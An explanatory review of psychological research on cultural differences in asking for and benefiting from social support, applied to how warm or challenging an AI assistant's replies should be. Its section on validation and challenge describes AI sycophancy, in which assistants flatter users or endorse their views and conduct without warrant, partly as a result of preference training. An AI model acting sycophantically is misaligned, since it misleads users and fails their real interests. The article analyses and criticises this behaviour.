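# Cultural differences in seeking support and how agreeable an AI assistant should be

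## Basic terms for social support, culture and assistant behaviour

Social support is the help and comfort people give one another in times of trouble. Societies differ in how readily people ask for it, which kinds bring relief, and how openly a friend may disagree. Psychologists have studied these differences for more than two decades, mostly by comparing East Asians and Asian Americans with European Americans. People now take the same troubles to AI assistants, which are programs that run on language models and answer in ordinary prose. Their answers vary in how warm they are and how much they disagree with the user. It is unsettled whether the findings about friends and families should guide those answers, partly because psychologists and AI researchers use some of the same words for different things.

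Suppose a user writes that their sister has stopped speaking to them after a quarrel over their father's care, in which the user accused her of leaving all the work to everyone else. The assistant could comfort the user by saying that it hurts when a sister shuts you out. It could advise them to send her a short message that avoids blame and proposes a time to divide up the tasks. It could challenge them by asking whether the sister might do things for their father that they never see. Or it could leave the quarrel alone and keep the user company by talking about the film they meant to watch that evening. A kind friend might do any of these, but the same person may welcome one and find another intrusive.

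### Kinds of support

*Culture and Social Support* (Taylor, Sherman and colleagues, 2004) defines social support as the perception or experience that one is loved, valued and part of a network of mutual assistance and obligations. Much of the theory about who asks for help depends on the idea of obligation.

Emotional support means warmth, nurture and reassurance that the person matters. Informational support helps someone understand a stressful event and work out what it requires. Instrumental support is tangible help in the form of money, goods or services. For the user in the quarrel, emotional support might be a friend's sympathy, informational support an explanation of what home care the father qualifies for, and instrumental support a cousin who drives him to hospital on Thursdays. Informational and instrumental support are both called problem-focused support because they address the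 problem itself. An AI assistant can provide a lot of information and draft the message to the sister, but it cannot sit with the father.

Support is solicited when the person asked for it and unsolicited when they did not. A user who asks only for help wording a message, but first gets two paragraphs of sympathy, has received unsolicited emotional support. A user who wanted to vent and gets a five-step plan has received unsolicited advice.

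A later review with the same main title, *Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008), separates explicit from implicit support. Explicit support is the advice, practical aid or comfort that a person gets by telling others about a specific problem. Implicit support is comfort that a person draws from relationships "without disclosing or discussing one's problems", such as by spending an evening with friends without mentioning the problem, or just thinking about them. Both kinds can provide comfort, so the distinction depends on whether the person gets it by disclosing the problem. A friend who hears the whole story of the quarrel and offers only sympathy is giving explicit support, since the user had to tell the story to get it.

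Older research uses a related term, perceived support, for the comfort people take from knowing that a support network exists, whether or not they use it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that implicit support is similar, but note that perceived support includes the belief that one could turn to these people for help if needed. Implicit support does not require this belief, and it involves doing something with other people. For example, going to an aunt's for dinner might calm a person who expects no help from her.

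By this definition, the reply about a film only approximates implicit support, because the user has already disclosed the quarrel. A user seeking purely implicit support would start a conversation about films and never mention the sister. The definition also requires a relationship to draw on, and it is far from obvious that a person has one with an assistant.

### Independent and interdependent selves

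Taylor and colleagues suspect that the usual idea of support, in which one person enlists another to deal with a problem, is Western. The theory behind this suspicion comes from Markus and Kitayama (1991). *Culture and the Self* contrasts two views of what a person is. People with an independent view of the self understand their behaviour mainly through their own thoughts, feelings and abilities. People with an interdependent view see themselves as part of a larger relationship, and their behaviour depends on what they believe the others in it think, feel and do.

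Markus and Kitayama illustrate the contrast between independent and interdependent selves with a large circle for the self and smaller circles around it for a mother, a friend and a co-worker. The self-descriptions that matter most to people with an independent self, such as "I am creative", lie in the part of the large circle that no other circle overlaps. For people with an interdependent self, the most important ones lie where the circles overlap, such as "I am very polite in front of my professor". Both kinds of people have inner lives and care about others. But people with an independent self look to others largely for comparison and to confirm who they are, while people with an interdependent self treat their own opinions and talents as secondary and restrain them when a relationship calls for it.

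Markus and Kitayama described the independent and interdependent selves as general tendencies of whole cultures, with many exceptions. They thought the prototypical American self might best describe White middle-class men of Western European descent, and that some selves might fit neither type. They still classed African, Latin American and many southern European cultures as interdependent, along with Japan and other Asian cultures.

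Later work has made that grouping hard to use. In *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy*, Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) surveyed adults in 33 nations and identified seven separate ways of being independent or interdependent, which cultural groups combine differently. In *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West*, Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues (2022) keep the distinction between independence and interdependence but divide interdependence by region. They argue that the East Asian form works mainly through avoiding conflict, the Arab form through self-assertion to protect the ingroup, the Latin American form through expressing emotions that resonate with others, and the South Asian form through argument that settles conflicts. Vignoles and colleagues rely on self-reports, whereas Kitayama and colleagues hold that people's reports of their own independence have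 little to do with their actual habits of thinking and feeling.

If the regional account is right, a user raised with the South Asian form might take a counterargument about the sister as a normal part of looking after a family, while one raised with the East Asian form might see it as a break in the relationship. Kitayama and Salvador (2023), in *Cultural Psychology*, go further and argue that no fixed list of behaviours marks a culture as independent or interdependent. For example, people may display emotion openly to express themselves in one place and to be close to others in another. The label "interdependent" is therefore a poor guide to which reply will help.

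An interdependent view could make people either more or less likely to ask for help, and Taylor and colleagues begin with both predictions. One is that interdependent people will ask more. If people are fundamentally connected, the sister's silence already concerns the family, and the group exists to help with problems like hers.

The argument that they will ask less starts from the same connectedness. Kim and colleagues reason that where people see relationships as freely chosen, someone who asks for help can assume that the other person will decline if it is too much, and so can ask with little caution. Where relationships come with duties that nobody chose, an aunt who hears about the quarrel can hardly decline. She has to do something, perhaps even take a side, because the user has raised a personal need that, on this view, should come second to the peace of the family. Psychologists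 use the term "relationship concerns" for worries that asking for support will burden others, disturb harmony, bring criticism or cause a loss of face. The evidence favours the prediction that people will ask less, at least for the Asian and Asian American groups that researchers have compared with European Americans.

### Validation, challenge and sycophancy

Comforting someone usually involves validation, but the term is too broad. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), a project on supportive dialogue systems, defines validation as acknowledging another person's emotional states, thoughts and actions, yet its scoring instructions cover only how well a reply validates emotions. In the quarrel, a reply could validate the user's feeling ("It makes sense that you feel hurt"), endorse a view of the sister ("She clearly doesn't care about your father") or endorse the user's conduct ("You were right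 to tell her so"). A reply can affirm the hurt without taking a position on the sister's motives or whether the accusation was fair.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a scheme for scoring replies. The scheme limits emotional validation to feelings and groups it with other kinds of soothing. Agreeing with the user's account of someone's motives, or with the user's moral verdict, counts as endorsing. Offering another reading of events counts as reframing. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on conduct and counts how often a model endorses what the user did.

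The separation is slightly blurred in practice. The sentence "it makes sense that you feel betrayed" names an emotion, but it also implies that the sister betrayed the user. Scoring schemes differ on how far a reply should go beyond what the user said. Chi and colleagues give the top mark for emotional validation only to replies that pick up fears the user has not named, and their sample sentence suggests "a deeper feeling of betrayal". In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) fault replies that invent or exaggerate what the user went through, such as using the word "traumatized" when the user mentioned only frustration. A reply could satisfy both schemes if the user really has the unnamed fear, but this is rarely clear from a few lines of text.

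Challenge means disputing a person's view or conduct, or raising a consideration that counts against it. Withholding agreement alone is not challenge. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses three assistants that show the difference, all with the same instructions about tone. One agrees with the user's views, one presents several perspectives without taking a side, and one questions the user's views and offers counterarguments.

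Holding tone fixed in this way assumes that an assistant's judgement (what it takes to be true or wise) can be separated from its manner (how directly, how warmly and in what order it puts things). Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, combine the two on a single scale, from a critical reply with very little validation to a "hyper-sycophantic" one that glorifies the user's perspective. A warm reply that disagrees has no obvious place on that scale. Pulipaka and colleagues score judgement and manner separately. In their example, a user believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it by peers, and the preferred reply is warm about the humiliation but firm that the earth is round.

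The way an assistant phrases a reply can still hide its judgement. Pulipaka and colleagues also fail a reply that opens with "the draft looks good" and places its one serious objection among minor edits, because the user may miss it. Cultures probably differ in how much indirectness readers can see through, so it would be hard to set a single limit on indirectness for every language.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Yu and Rau stress that validation is a fault only when it is excessive. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, apply the idea to factual claims, evaluations and feelings, and they warn against attributing a human flatterer's motives to the assistant. Unlike an employee who flatters the boss to gain something, an assistant flatters because of its training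 data and objectives.

Researchers do not fully agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether they favour the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are overt or show only in framing, omission and tone. Of the 106 experts it also surveyed, about 94 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most recognised open flattery as sycophancy, but there was no such agreement about softened feedback or tactful silence.

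Researchers also disagree about whether comforting a user is sycophantic. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy, lists emotional validation and moral endorsement as separate behaviours but treats both as signs of the problem, arguing that comfort without critique risks emotional overdependence. Pulipaka and colleagues object that this can count warranted warmth as failure. The objection seems right for the quarrel, since an assistant can sympathise with the user over a sister's silence without judging who was at fault. The worry about dependence applies more to a reply that offers sympathy but leaves out something the user needs to hear.

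If a user gets a date wrong, the facts show whether agreement is warranted. For personal advice, where nobody can look up the answer, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare a model's replies with human replies to similar questions. They measure sycophancy as the gap between how often the model and the humans endorse the user. The result therefore depends on which humans wrote the replies.

### Where an assistant's level of agreement comes from

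An assistant can develop a typical level of agreement through preference training without anyone choosing that level. In preference training, a model produces two or more answers to the same message and a person picks the best one. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected ones less probable. Over many such choices, the model takes on whatever the chosen answers tended to share, which may be accuracy, a clear layout or agreement. If people pick replies that take their side somewhat more often than replies that question them, the model shifts towards taking the user's side. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to this incentive, since users tend to rate sycophantic models as better and to trust them more.

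Developers usually pool people's choices to train one model. Someone who wants frank answers and someone who finds contradiction rude both influence that model, and the resulting level of agreeableness may suit neither of them. If most of the people choosing live in one country, that country's habits will have the most influence. Developers can adjust the level afterwards, and some try, but such a correction changes the assistant for everyone at once. Ye and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025.

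Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems that serve people with different values and preferences, instead of one averaged person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues extend the idea to people outside the conversation, so a good reply about the quarrel would also have to be acceptable to the sister.

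## Why some people hold back from asking for support

An interdependent view of the self could lead people to ask for more help or for less. Taylor and colleagues tested this in three studies of students, and in each one, those of Asian background reported using less support than European Americans did. The reason is harder to establish. The usual explanation is that they worry about how asking would affect their relationships. Evidence supports this explanation, but less strongly than later summaries of the research suggest.

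### The size of the difference

In the first study, Taylor and colleagues asked 56 European American students in California and 56 Korean students in Seoul a single open question: "What are the kind of things you do to relieve stress?" Among the European Americans, 57.1 per cent mentioned social support, compared with 39.3 per cent of the Koreans. Both groups listed about the same number of strategies, so the gap was not due to the Koreans writing less. With samples this small, though, the difference is only just statistically significant.

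The question was also so open-ended that the two groups might have had different kinds of stress in mind. The coders counted both being with friends and talking to them as social support, so the category mixes implicit and explicit support.

In the second study, 72 California students each described their worst recent social problem and their worst recent academic one, then rated on a five-point scale how much they had used various ways of coping. European Americans averaged 3.47 for seeking support, compared with 3.02 for Asians and Asian Americans. The gap was clear for emotional support (3.63 against 3.08), but for advice and practical help it was small enough to be chance (3.31 against 2.97). European Americans also reported more planning and more direct action.

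The third study had 157 students and covered only social problems. This time European Americans scored higher on both emotional support (3.79 against 3.46) and problem-focused support (3.87 against 3.47), and the groups did not differ in their other ways of coping.

These gaps are modest. For comparison, Kim, Sherman and colleagues (2006), in *Pursuit of Comfort and Pursuit of Harmony*, found a gap of 0.46 points between European Americans and Asian Americans who had received no special instructions. In the same experiment, women scored 0.51 points higher than men. Someone who knows only that a student is Korean American can predict very little about whether the student will ask for help.

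If culture produces the difference, people who have spent more of their lives in Asian societies should ask for less support. The evidence on immigrant generations supports this but doesn't settle it. In the third study by Taylor and colleagues, Asian immigrants averaged 3.28 for seeking support, US-born Asian Americans 3.52 and European Americans 3.87. That is the predicted order, but the difference between immigrants and US-born Asian Americans could be due to chance. In the second study, second-generation students reported clearly more help from their families than immigrants and Asian nationals did. Taylor and colleagues point out that the second-generation students' parents may have been in a better position to help. The immigrants in that study had also arrived at an average age of six and a half, so most had grown up largely in the United States.

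In their 2008 review, Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the difference between generations as reliable. Their argument that minority status cannot be the whole explanation has better support, because researchers found similar gaps when they compared European Americans with Koreans in Korea and Japanese in Japan.

### Relationship concerns as an explanation

To collect possible reasons, Taylor and colleagues told two mixed groups of students about the first results and asked them to discuss why Asians and Asian Americans might use less support. The students suggested that sharing a problem disturbs group harmony, invites criticism and causes a loss of face, that worried friends make the problem worse, and that people ought to deal with their own problems. Because the students were explaining a result they had just heard, they may have offered plausible stories rather than their actual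 reasons.

The researchers then turned the suggestions into 38 statements, and the 157 students in the third study rated how much each would matter in deciding whether to seek help. Students of Asian background rated all five kinds of reason higher than European Americans did. For harmony, for example, their average rating was 2.65, compared with 2.05 for European Americans.

Higher ratings alone don't show that these worries explain the gap. For that, Taylor and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. It produced four coefficients, each on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 a very strong one:

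- Students of Asian background sought less support (−.18).
- They also had stronger relationship concerns (.32).
- Among students of the same background, those with stronger concerns sought less support (−.45).
- Among students with equally strong concerns, background made almost no further difference (−.04).

Multiplying the two middle links (.32 × −.45) gives −.144, the part of the gap that runs through relationship concerns. Adding the remaining −.04 gives −.184, which matches the original −.18 apart from rounding. So the concerns account for about four fifths of the difference between the groups.

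Cultural background accounts for little of the variation in how much support students sought. Squaring its coefficient of −.18 gives about .03, or roughly 3 per cent of the variation. A similar calculation for relationship concerns gives about a fifth, so these concerns predict support seeking much better than background does.

The analysis cannot show that the worries came before the reluctance to ask for help. A student who rarely asks for help may decide afterwards that asking would only have upset people, and the results would be much the same. Students in this study first rated how they had coped and then rated their reasons. A critical family could also make a student both worry about asking and avoid doing it.

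The four-fifths figure did not replicate well either. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2006 with 152 students, comparing European Americans with a combined group of Asian and Latino Americans. The gap was smaller (.15) and not quite significant. The link from background to relationship concerns was .21 and the link from concerns to seeking support was .35. Multiplying them gives about .07, which is half the gap. Only 13 Latino Americans took part, so the result is weak evidence about them.

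### Self-reliance and help that comes unasked

People might also hold back for reasons other than fear of harming a relationship. They may expect their family to notice the trouble and step in without being asked, or they may believe that people should solve their own problems.

In 2006, Kim and colleagues tested whether some people hold back from asking for support because they expect to get help without asking. Students rated statements such as one saying that people close to them will take care of their needs without being asked. Asian and Latino Americans agreed more than European Americans did (a link of .29), but students who agreed sought about as much support as those who did not (.02). The expectation would need both links to explain a group difference in seeking support, and their product is close to zero. The groups do differ in how much unasked help they expect, but this expectation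 doesn't seem to stop anyone from asking.

The evidence against self-reliance as an explanation is less convincing. In the third study by Taylor and colleagues, students of Asian background rated it highest among the reasons (3.12, against 2.54 for European Americans). But students who rated one reason highly tended to rate all of them highly, so the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions behind many answers. The main dimension, which they named relationship concerns, correlated strongly with all five reasons, including self-reliance. A much weaker dimension, which they named independence concerns, combined high self-reliance with low fear of criticism.

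Only the weaker dimension served as the rival explanation, and it neither differed reliably between the groups nor predicted who sought support. So a wish for independence that is separate from worry about other people probably explains little. But the "relationship concerns" score already included much of what students meant by self-reliance. In the quarrel over the father's care, for example, someone who thinks "I should sort this out with my sister myself" may be both stating a principle and sparing an aunt the worry, and may not know which matters more.

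### Experiments and observed behaviour

If close relationships make people cautious, thinking about them should affect how willing people are to ask for support. Kim and colleagues tested this with 102 Asian American and 277 European American students. Some wrote down their five most important personal goals, some the goals of a group they felt close to, and some the goals of a group they did not feel close to. A control group wrote nothing. Everyone then described a current social problem and rated how much they would seek support for it.

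The writing made no difference for European Americans. Asian Americans averaged 3.18 after writing nothing, 3.56 after writing about a close group, 3.99 after writing about a distant group, and 4.05 after writing about their own goals. Kim and colleagues conclude that Asian Americans usually think about their close relationships anyway, so a reminder changes little, while thinking about themselves or strangers relieves the worry.

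That is a reasonable reading, but the close group's score does not fit it well. Asian Americans who wrote about a close group were less willing to ask for support than those who wrote about their own goals, but if anything slightly more willing than those who wrote nothing. The experiment does not show that thinking about family makes people less willing to ask than they ordinarily are. The 2008 review says that reflecting on their relationships reduced Asian Americans' willingness to seek support, which is true only in comparison with the other writing tasks.

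A second experiment had students name their problem before the writing task, so that the writing could not affect which problem they chose. The averages for Asian and Latino Americans fell in the same order as before, with 3.23 after no writing, 3.55 after writing about a close group and 3.97 after writing about personal goals. The close-group average did not differ reliably from either of the others. Both experiments show that a few minutes of writing about personal goals makes these students report being more willing to ask for support, so their reluctance is not a fixed trait.

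All of this evidence comes from what people say they do or would do. *Culture and social support: neural bases and biological impact* (Sherman, Kim and Taylor, 2009) describes an experiment that observed the behaviour of romantic couples in which both partners were European American or both were Asian American. One partner had to prepare a speech while the other worked on an easy or hard puzzle, and a hidden camera recorded whether the speaker asked for help or comfort. Asian Americans asked more when their partner had the easy puzzle, while European Americans asked equally often in both cases.

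This is consistent with not wanting to burden a busy partner, but the Asian Americans may also have considered that a busy partner is a worse source of help. Sherman, Kim and Taylor suggest a difference in attention. In their example, someone who needs to get to the airport may think mainly of the friend with a car, while someone else notices how little time the friend has and takes the bus. The experiment can't separate noticing a partner's workload from worrying about it. The result is also hard to weigh because the 2009 chapter lists the study as a manuscript in preparation and doesn't give the number of couples or the size of the effect.

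The fear of criticism may be partly accurate. Kim and colleagues describe a 2008 conference poster by Chu, Kim and Sherman, in which students watched a video of a young woman who had just been through something stressful and who either asked another person for support or only got in touch. European American students thought better of her when she asked, while Asian American students, especially those born in Asia, thought worse of her. The worse students thought of her for asking, the less they said they sought support themselves. An Asian American student whose friends mostly share the same background could therefore be right to expect to lose some standing by asking. But a poster is thin evidence, so I consider this finding only suggestive.

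### Expecting others to say no

Relationship concerns play a smaller role in the larger recent studies. *Cultural differences in social support seeking* (Zheng, Masuda and colleagues, 2021) first compared 401 Japanese students with 370 European Canadian students. The Canadians sought support slightly more often (3.40 against 3.24). The researchers then surveyed 495 Japanese and 461 European American adults online, whose average age was about 40, and found a wider gap (2.95 against 2.53).

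The gap was 0.37 points after adjusting for age, gender, social status and how the adults felt about their problem. Relationship concerns accounted for only 0.045 points of it, or about 12 per cent. Empathic concern, the tendency to feel sympathy for people in trouble, accounted for 0.117 points, or nearly a third. Together, the two accounted for less than half of the gap.

The share that relationship concerns explain fell from about 80 per cent in 2004 to half in 2006 and 12 per cent in the online survey. Some of this drop may come from the measures, because only the 2004 score included self-reliance. The samples also differed, and shares from small samples are unstable. Still, the 12 per cent figure comes from by far the largest sample, which consisted of adults in two countries instead of students in California.

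In the Nagoya doctoral dissertation *Social Support Seeking*, Zheng suggests that sympathy for others affects whether people ask for help themselves because people tend to assume that others are like them. Someone who would gladly help a friend therefore expects friends to be glad to help. Two further studies in the dissertation fit this account. People with more empathic concern expected others to be more willing to help, and that expectation explained the link between empathic concern and seeking support. Zheng attributes the Japanese participants' lower empathic concern to a tendency to see suffering as the result of breaking social norms.

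On this account, a person might not tell an aunt about a family quarrel because they doubt she would want to help, even if telling her would do no harm. They could well be wrong, because research cited by Zheng shows that people generally underestimate how often others will agree to a direct request.

The empathy account rests on the same kind of one-off survey, so the order of cause and effect is again a guess. It also assumes that Japanese and North American participants mean the same thing when they rate how soft-hearted they are. Zheng and colleagues warn that such ratings may not compare well across cultures. They mention a study of 63 countries in which more collectivistic countries had higher empathic concern, the opposite of what their explanation requires.

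### Indian adults and the limits of collectivism

Evidence from India is the main challenge to the explanation researchers often give for findings on East Asians and Asian Americans, which is that collectivism, the priority of group goals over personal ones, makes people reluctant to ask for support. If collectivism were the cause, Indians should resemble the Japanese. *Cultural Variation in Communal Versus Exchange Norms* (Miller, Akiyama and Kapadia, 2017) compared how Indian, Japanese and American adults responded to short stories about someone in need. The Japanese had the strongest relationship concerns and the most negative view of support, followed by the Americans. The Indians had the fewest concerns and were the most comfortable.

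Miller and colleagues explain this with two sets of norms about helping. Under exchange norms, help creates a debt. If a cousin drives your father to hospital, you owe the cousin something of similar value, and asking again before you have repaid it feels like taking advantage. Under communal norms, the cousin drives because your father needs to get there, and nobody keeps count. Indians relied on exchange norms less than the Japanese and Americans. People who relied more on exchange norms viewed support more negatively, and relationship concerns accounted for that link.

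Exchange norms cannot be the only factor, because the Japanese and Americans both relied on them and the Japanese still worried more. According to Zheng and colleagues, exchange norms explain why Indians were more comfortable than the other two groups, while relationship concerns explain why the Japanese were less comfortable than Americans. The use of exchange norms also depends on who is helping. Miller and colleagues found that both the Japanese and Americans used these norms more than Indians did in everyday support between friends, but only Americans did so between siblings.

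*A Cultural Psychology of Agency* (Miller, Goyal and Wice, 2017) reports that Indians tend to treat helping as a duty that comes with one's role, while Americans treat it as a personal choice. Indians also associated high satisfaction both with doing what others expected of them and with acting on their own wishes. This creates a difficulty for the argument by Kim and colleagues that duty makes asking harder. An aunt who cannot refuse but finds it satisfying to help is easy to ask. She can also be counted on to say yes, which fits the idea that expectations of others' willingness matter. Obligation therefore seems to discourage asking only under some conditions, such as when help leaves a debt or the helper is likely to resent it. The effect may also depend on how freely people can enter and leave relationships.

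I think this is enough to reject collectivism as the explanation, but not relationship concerns. If anything, it shows that those concerns affect a wider range of people. The evidence conflicts on one point. According to the 2008 review, students of Indian background in the American studies also used less support than European Americans. There were few of these students, though, and students living among Americans may face different norms from adults in India. Miller and colleagues also measured how people felt about support in their stories, not how often they ask for it.

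People of non-Asian backgrounds have relationship concerns too. For *The Complexity of Cultural Mismatch in Higher Education*, Chang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 71 American students who were the first in their families to go to college, about half of them White. Most relied on themselves and made little use of support because they worried about burdening others, being judged or making matters worse. In the online survey by Zheng and colleagues, European Americans and Japanese people with more relationship concerns tended to seek less support, and the correlation was somewhat stronger among the European Americans (−.21) than among the Japanese (−.11).

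## What explicit, implicit and unsolicited support do to the person who receives them

The matching hypothesis holds that support works when it matches what the distressed person needs and wants. If so, people who hold back from asking for support may lose little when the support they would get doesn't suit them. Kim and colleagues take the hypothesis from Cohen and Wills (1985) and extend it to culture. In their version, Asians and Asian Americans should gain more from implicit support and European Americans more from explicit support, because those are the usual forms in each group. The original hypothesis is about individuals and the extension is about groups, so evidence for one need not support the other.

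### The cortisol experiment

*Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support* (Taylor, Welch and colleagues, 2007) provides the best-known evidence for the cultural version. In the study, 81 undergraduates, 41 of them Asian or Asian American and 40 European American, took the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure that reliably raises the stress hormone cortisol. Each student had three minutes to prepare a speech on why they would make a good administrative assistant. They later counted backwards aloud from 2,083 by 13s for five minutes, while an experimenter urged them to go faster, and then gave the speech.

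Between the preparation and the counting, each student did one of three writing tasks, chosen at random. For explicit support, some wrote a letter asking someone close to them for advice and support with the coming tasks. For implicit support, others wrote about a group they were close to and what mattered to them about it. The rest wrote about campus landmarks for a tour. Students rated their distress before and after the test, and gave saliva samples at the start and again 25 and 45 minutes after the counting began. The table shows the average changes, with cortisol measured at 25 minutes.

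| Students | Writing task | Change in distress | Change in cortisol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Asian American | Letter asking for support | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Asian and Asian American | Close group | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| Asian and Asian American | Campus landmarks | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| European American | Letter asking for support | −0.44 | 0.15 |
| European American | Close group | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| European American | Campus landmarks | 0.16 | −0.05 |

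The distress scores are relative to the whole sample, so a negative score means that distress rose less than average, not that it fell. Cortisol is on a logarithmic scale, where a positive number means that it rose and a negative number means that it fell.

Asian and Asian American students were more distressed after writing the letter than after writing about a close group (p = .05), and perhaps more than after writing about landmarks (p = .09). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tasks had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be .05 or lower. Cortisol was also higher after the letter than after writing about landmarks (p = .05), and perhaps higher than after writing about a close group (p = .06). But writing about a close group was no better than writing about landmarks for either distress (p = .84) or cortisol (p = .98).

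Among European Americans, cortisol rose more after writing about a close group than after writing about landmarks (p = .03), and perhaps more than after the letter (p = .096). The average rise was larger after the letter than after writing about landmarks, but not reliably so (p = .29). Distress was lowest after the letter, but none of the differences in distress was significant.

The evidence is mainly that each group was harmed by the kind of support expected to suit the other group, and it is stronger for cortisol than for distress. Neither group clearly benefited from the kind that was supposed to suit it, so Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that each group benefits more from its own kind holds only as a comparison between the two kinds.

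Even the conclusion that there was harm depends on how the landmarks task affected students. The stress test normally raises cortisol, yet students who had written about landmarks showed no rise. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the task distracted them, or that thinking about a campus they valued calmed them. If so, the Asian and Asian American letter writers may have had only the usual reaction to the test, and the other two tasks may have reduced it. A fourth group that wrote nothing would have helped to settle this.

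The letter writers also received no support, since no reply could have arrived before the counting began, so the experiment shows the effect of asking for help rather than receiving it. Writing the letter kept their minds on the counting ahead, while the other two tasks distracted participants from it. That might explain the Asian and Asian American results even if participants weren't worried about their relationships, but it would not explain why European Americans reacted differently.

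The 81 students were in six groups of 13 or 14. Two groups that small must differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, for the difference to be significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit from implicit support. The harmful effects are also uncertain, because the researchers made a dozen comparisons using a test that does not correct for their number, and the lowest p-value was .03. But Taylor and colleagues had predicted the pattern, and the overall interaction between culture and writing task was significant for both distress and cortisol (p = .03 each).

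Taylor and colleagues recorded heart rate and blood pressure every two minutes and found no effect on either. They suggest that both change too quickly for averages to capture. The "Asian and Asian American" group also combined several nationalities and included too few immigrants to analyse separately.

Later accounts often overstate the results or misdescribe the experiment. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (2015), a review of research using the procedure, reports the cortisol differences without qualification, although two of the four comparisons behind them fell short of statistical significance. *Did you really need to ask?* (Lawley, Willett and colleagues, 2019) says the experiment compared requested and unrequested support, but no participant received unrequested support.

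No direct replication appears to exist. A small pilot, *Providing Support Differentially Affects Asian American and Latinx Psychosocial and Physiological Well-Being* (2022), also measured cortisol, but in people who gave support to family or friends. It had no European American group.

### Support in daily life

Results from studies of ordinary days are more mixed. Kim and colleagues' 2008 review describes a study in which Korean and European American students filled in an online diary every day for a week. Each day they recorded their most stressful event, how many people they had been in touch with afterwards and how many of those they had told about it. The researchers counted the people told as explicit support and the others as implicit support. The European Americans used more explicit support than the Koreans, and less implicit support.

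On days when Koreans had more contact of either kind, they were more satisfied with life. For European Americans, only the number of people they told made a difference. But Koreans also felt more regret and shame when they told more people, while European Americans did not. A Korean student who tells an aunt about a family quarrel might therefore be glad she talked but also wish she had kept quiet. In the cortisol experiment, by contrast, asking for support seemed only to make things worse.

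The diary study also gives some sign that implicit support helps, which the experiment did not. The evidence is weak, because people may see more friends on good days, and may feel ashamed because of what happened rather than because they talked about it. The review lists the study as a manuscript in preparation and doesn't give the number of students or the size of the effects.

In *Cultural differences in stress and affection following social support receipt* (Pourmand, Lawley and Lehman, 2021), 78 students in Singapore and 85 in the United States divided the previous day into episodes and rated each one, then did the same for a second day. In Singapore, stress was 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale after an episode in which the student had received support, and affection was 0.37 points lower. American students showed no reliable change in either.

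The researchers controlled for stress in the earlier episode, but this may not be enough. A student who gets help before an exam still has to sit the exam, and the students in Singapore may have received help with longer-lasting problems. The study also combined advice, practical help and comfort, so it cannot show which was stressful.

To test the cultural matching hypothesis more closely, Pourmand and colleagues predicted that support that builds self-esteem would suit Americans and support that builds closeness would suit Singaporeans. The first prediction largely held. When American students felt that support had boosted their self-esteem, they felt more affection afterwards, while Singaporean students felt slightly more stress. But support that built closeness was followed by more affection only among the Americans. After this second prediction failed, the researchers suggested that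 Singaporeans may take closeness for granted in a relationship.

East Asians may still draw comfort from perceived support, the sense that others are there for them, so none of this means that support matters less to them. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2025), a meta-analysis of 604 studies focused on perceived support because earlier evidence suggested that it benefits people more than the help they actually receive.

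Uchida, Kitayama and colleagues (2008), in *Is perceived emotional support beneficial?*, found that European American students who perceived more emotional support had only slightly more positive feelings. This link disappeared when the researchers controlled for self-esteem, but even then it remained among Japanese and Filipino students. A second study compared middle-aged Japanese and American adults on several measures of well-being and physical health. The researchers concluded from both studies that culture strongly affects how much perceived support benefits people.

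European Americans may still benefit from feeling supported. If a friend's care raises someone's self-esteem, and this improves their mood, then comparing only people with equal self-esteem hides the benefit. Morling, Uchida and Frentrup (2015), in *Social Support in Two Cultures*, interpret the earlier results this way, with self-esteem as the link between support and well-being. The finding may therefore show that support works in different ways in the two groups.

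### Help that comes without a request

A person can also avoid asking if someone notices the problem and steps in. Mojaverian and Kim (2013), in *Interpreting a Helping Hand*, tested whether this suits Asian Americans better than having to ask. Students worked on a stressful task alongside someone who worked for the researchers and posed as a student majoring in maths. Some could ask this person for help, while others received help before they could ask.

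Asian Americans who received unsolicited help reported more positive emotions, more confidence in their academic ability, and less stress from the task. For European Americans, it made little difference. In a second study, students imagined situations such as struggling to pay their bills and getting advice from a sister, with or without asking for it. Again, only Asian Americans clearly preferred the unsolicited advice.

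These results suggest a narrower explanation for the cortisol experiment. Having to ask for help may bother Asian Americans more than having someone discuss their problem. The sister's advice addresses the money problem openly, so it isn't implicit support, yet Asian Americans responded well to it. Mojaverian and Kim argue that unsolicited help feels like a sign of real care. In the laboratory comparison, however, anyone who could have asked for help but didn't would have worked without it, so the worse results in that condition could partly reflect a lack of help.

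In a follow-up study in *Helping to Inspire* (Mojaverian, 2014), 175 students read about a teaching assistant who helped a struggling student. On a seven-point scale, Asian Americans rated the assistant's effectiveness at 6.07 when the help was unsolicited and 5.24 when the student had asked for it. European Americans gave almost the same ratings in both cases, but they thought the student was less motivated if she had not asked (4.64 against 5.66). Unsolicited help may therefore affect how others see the person who receives it.

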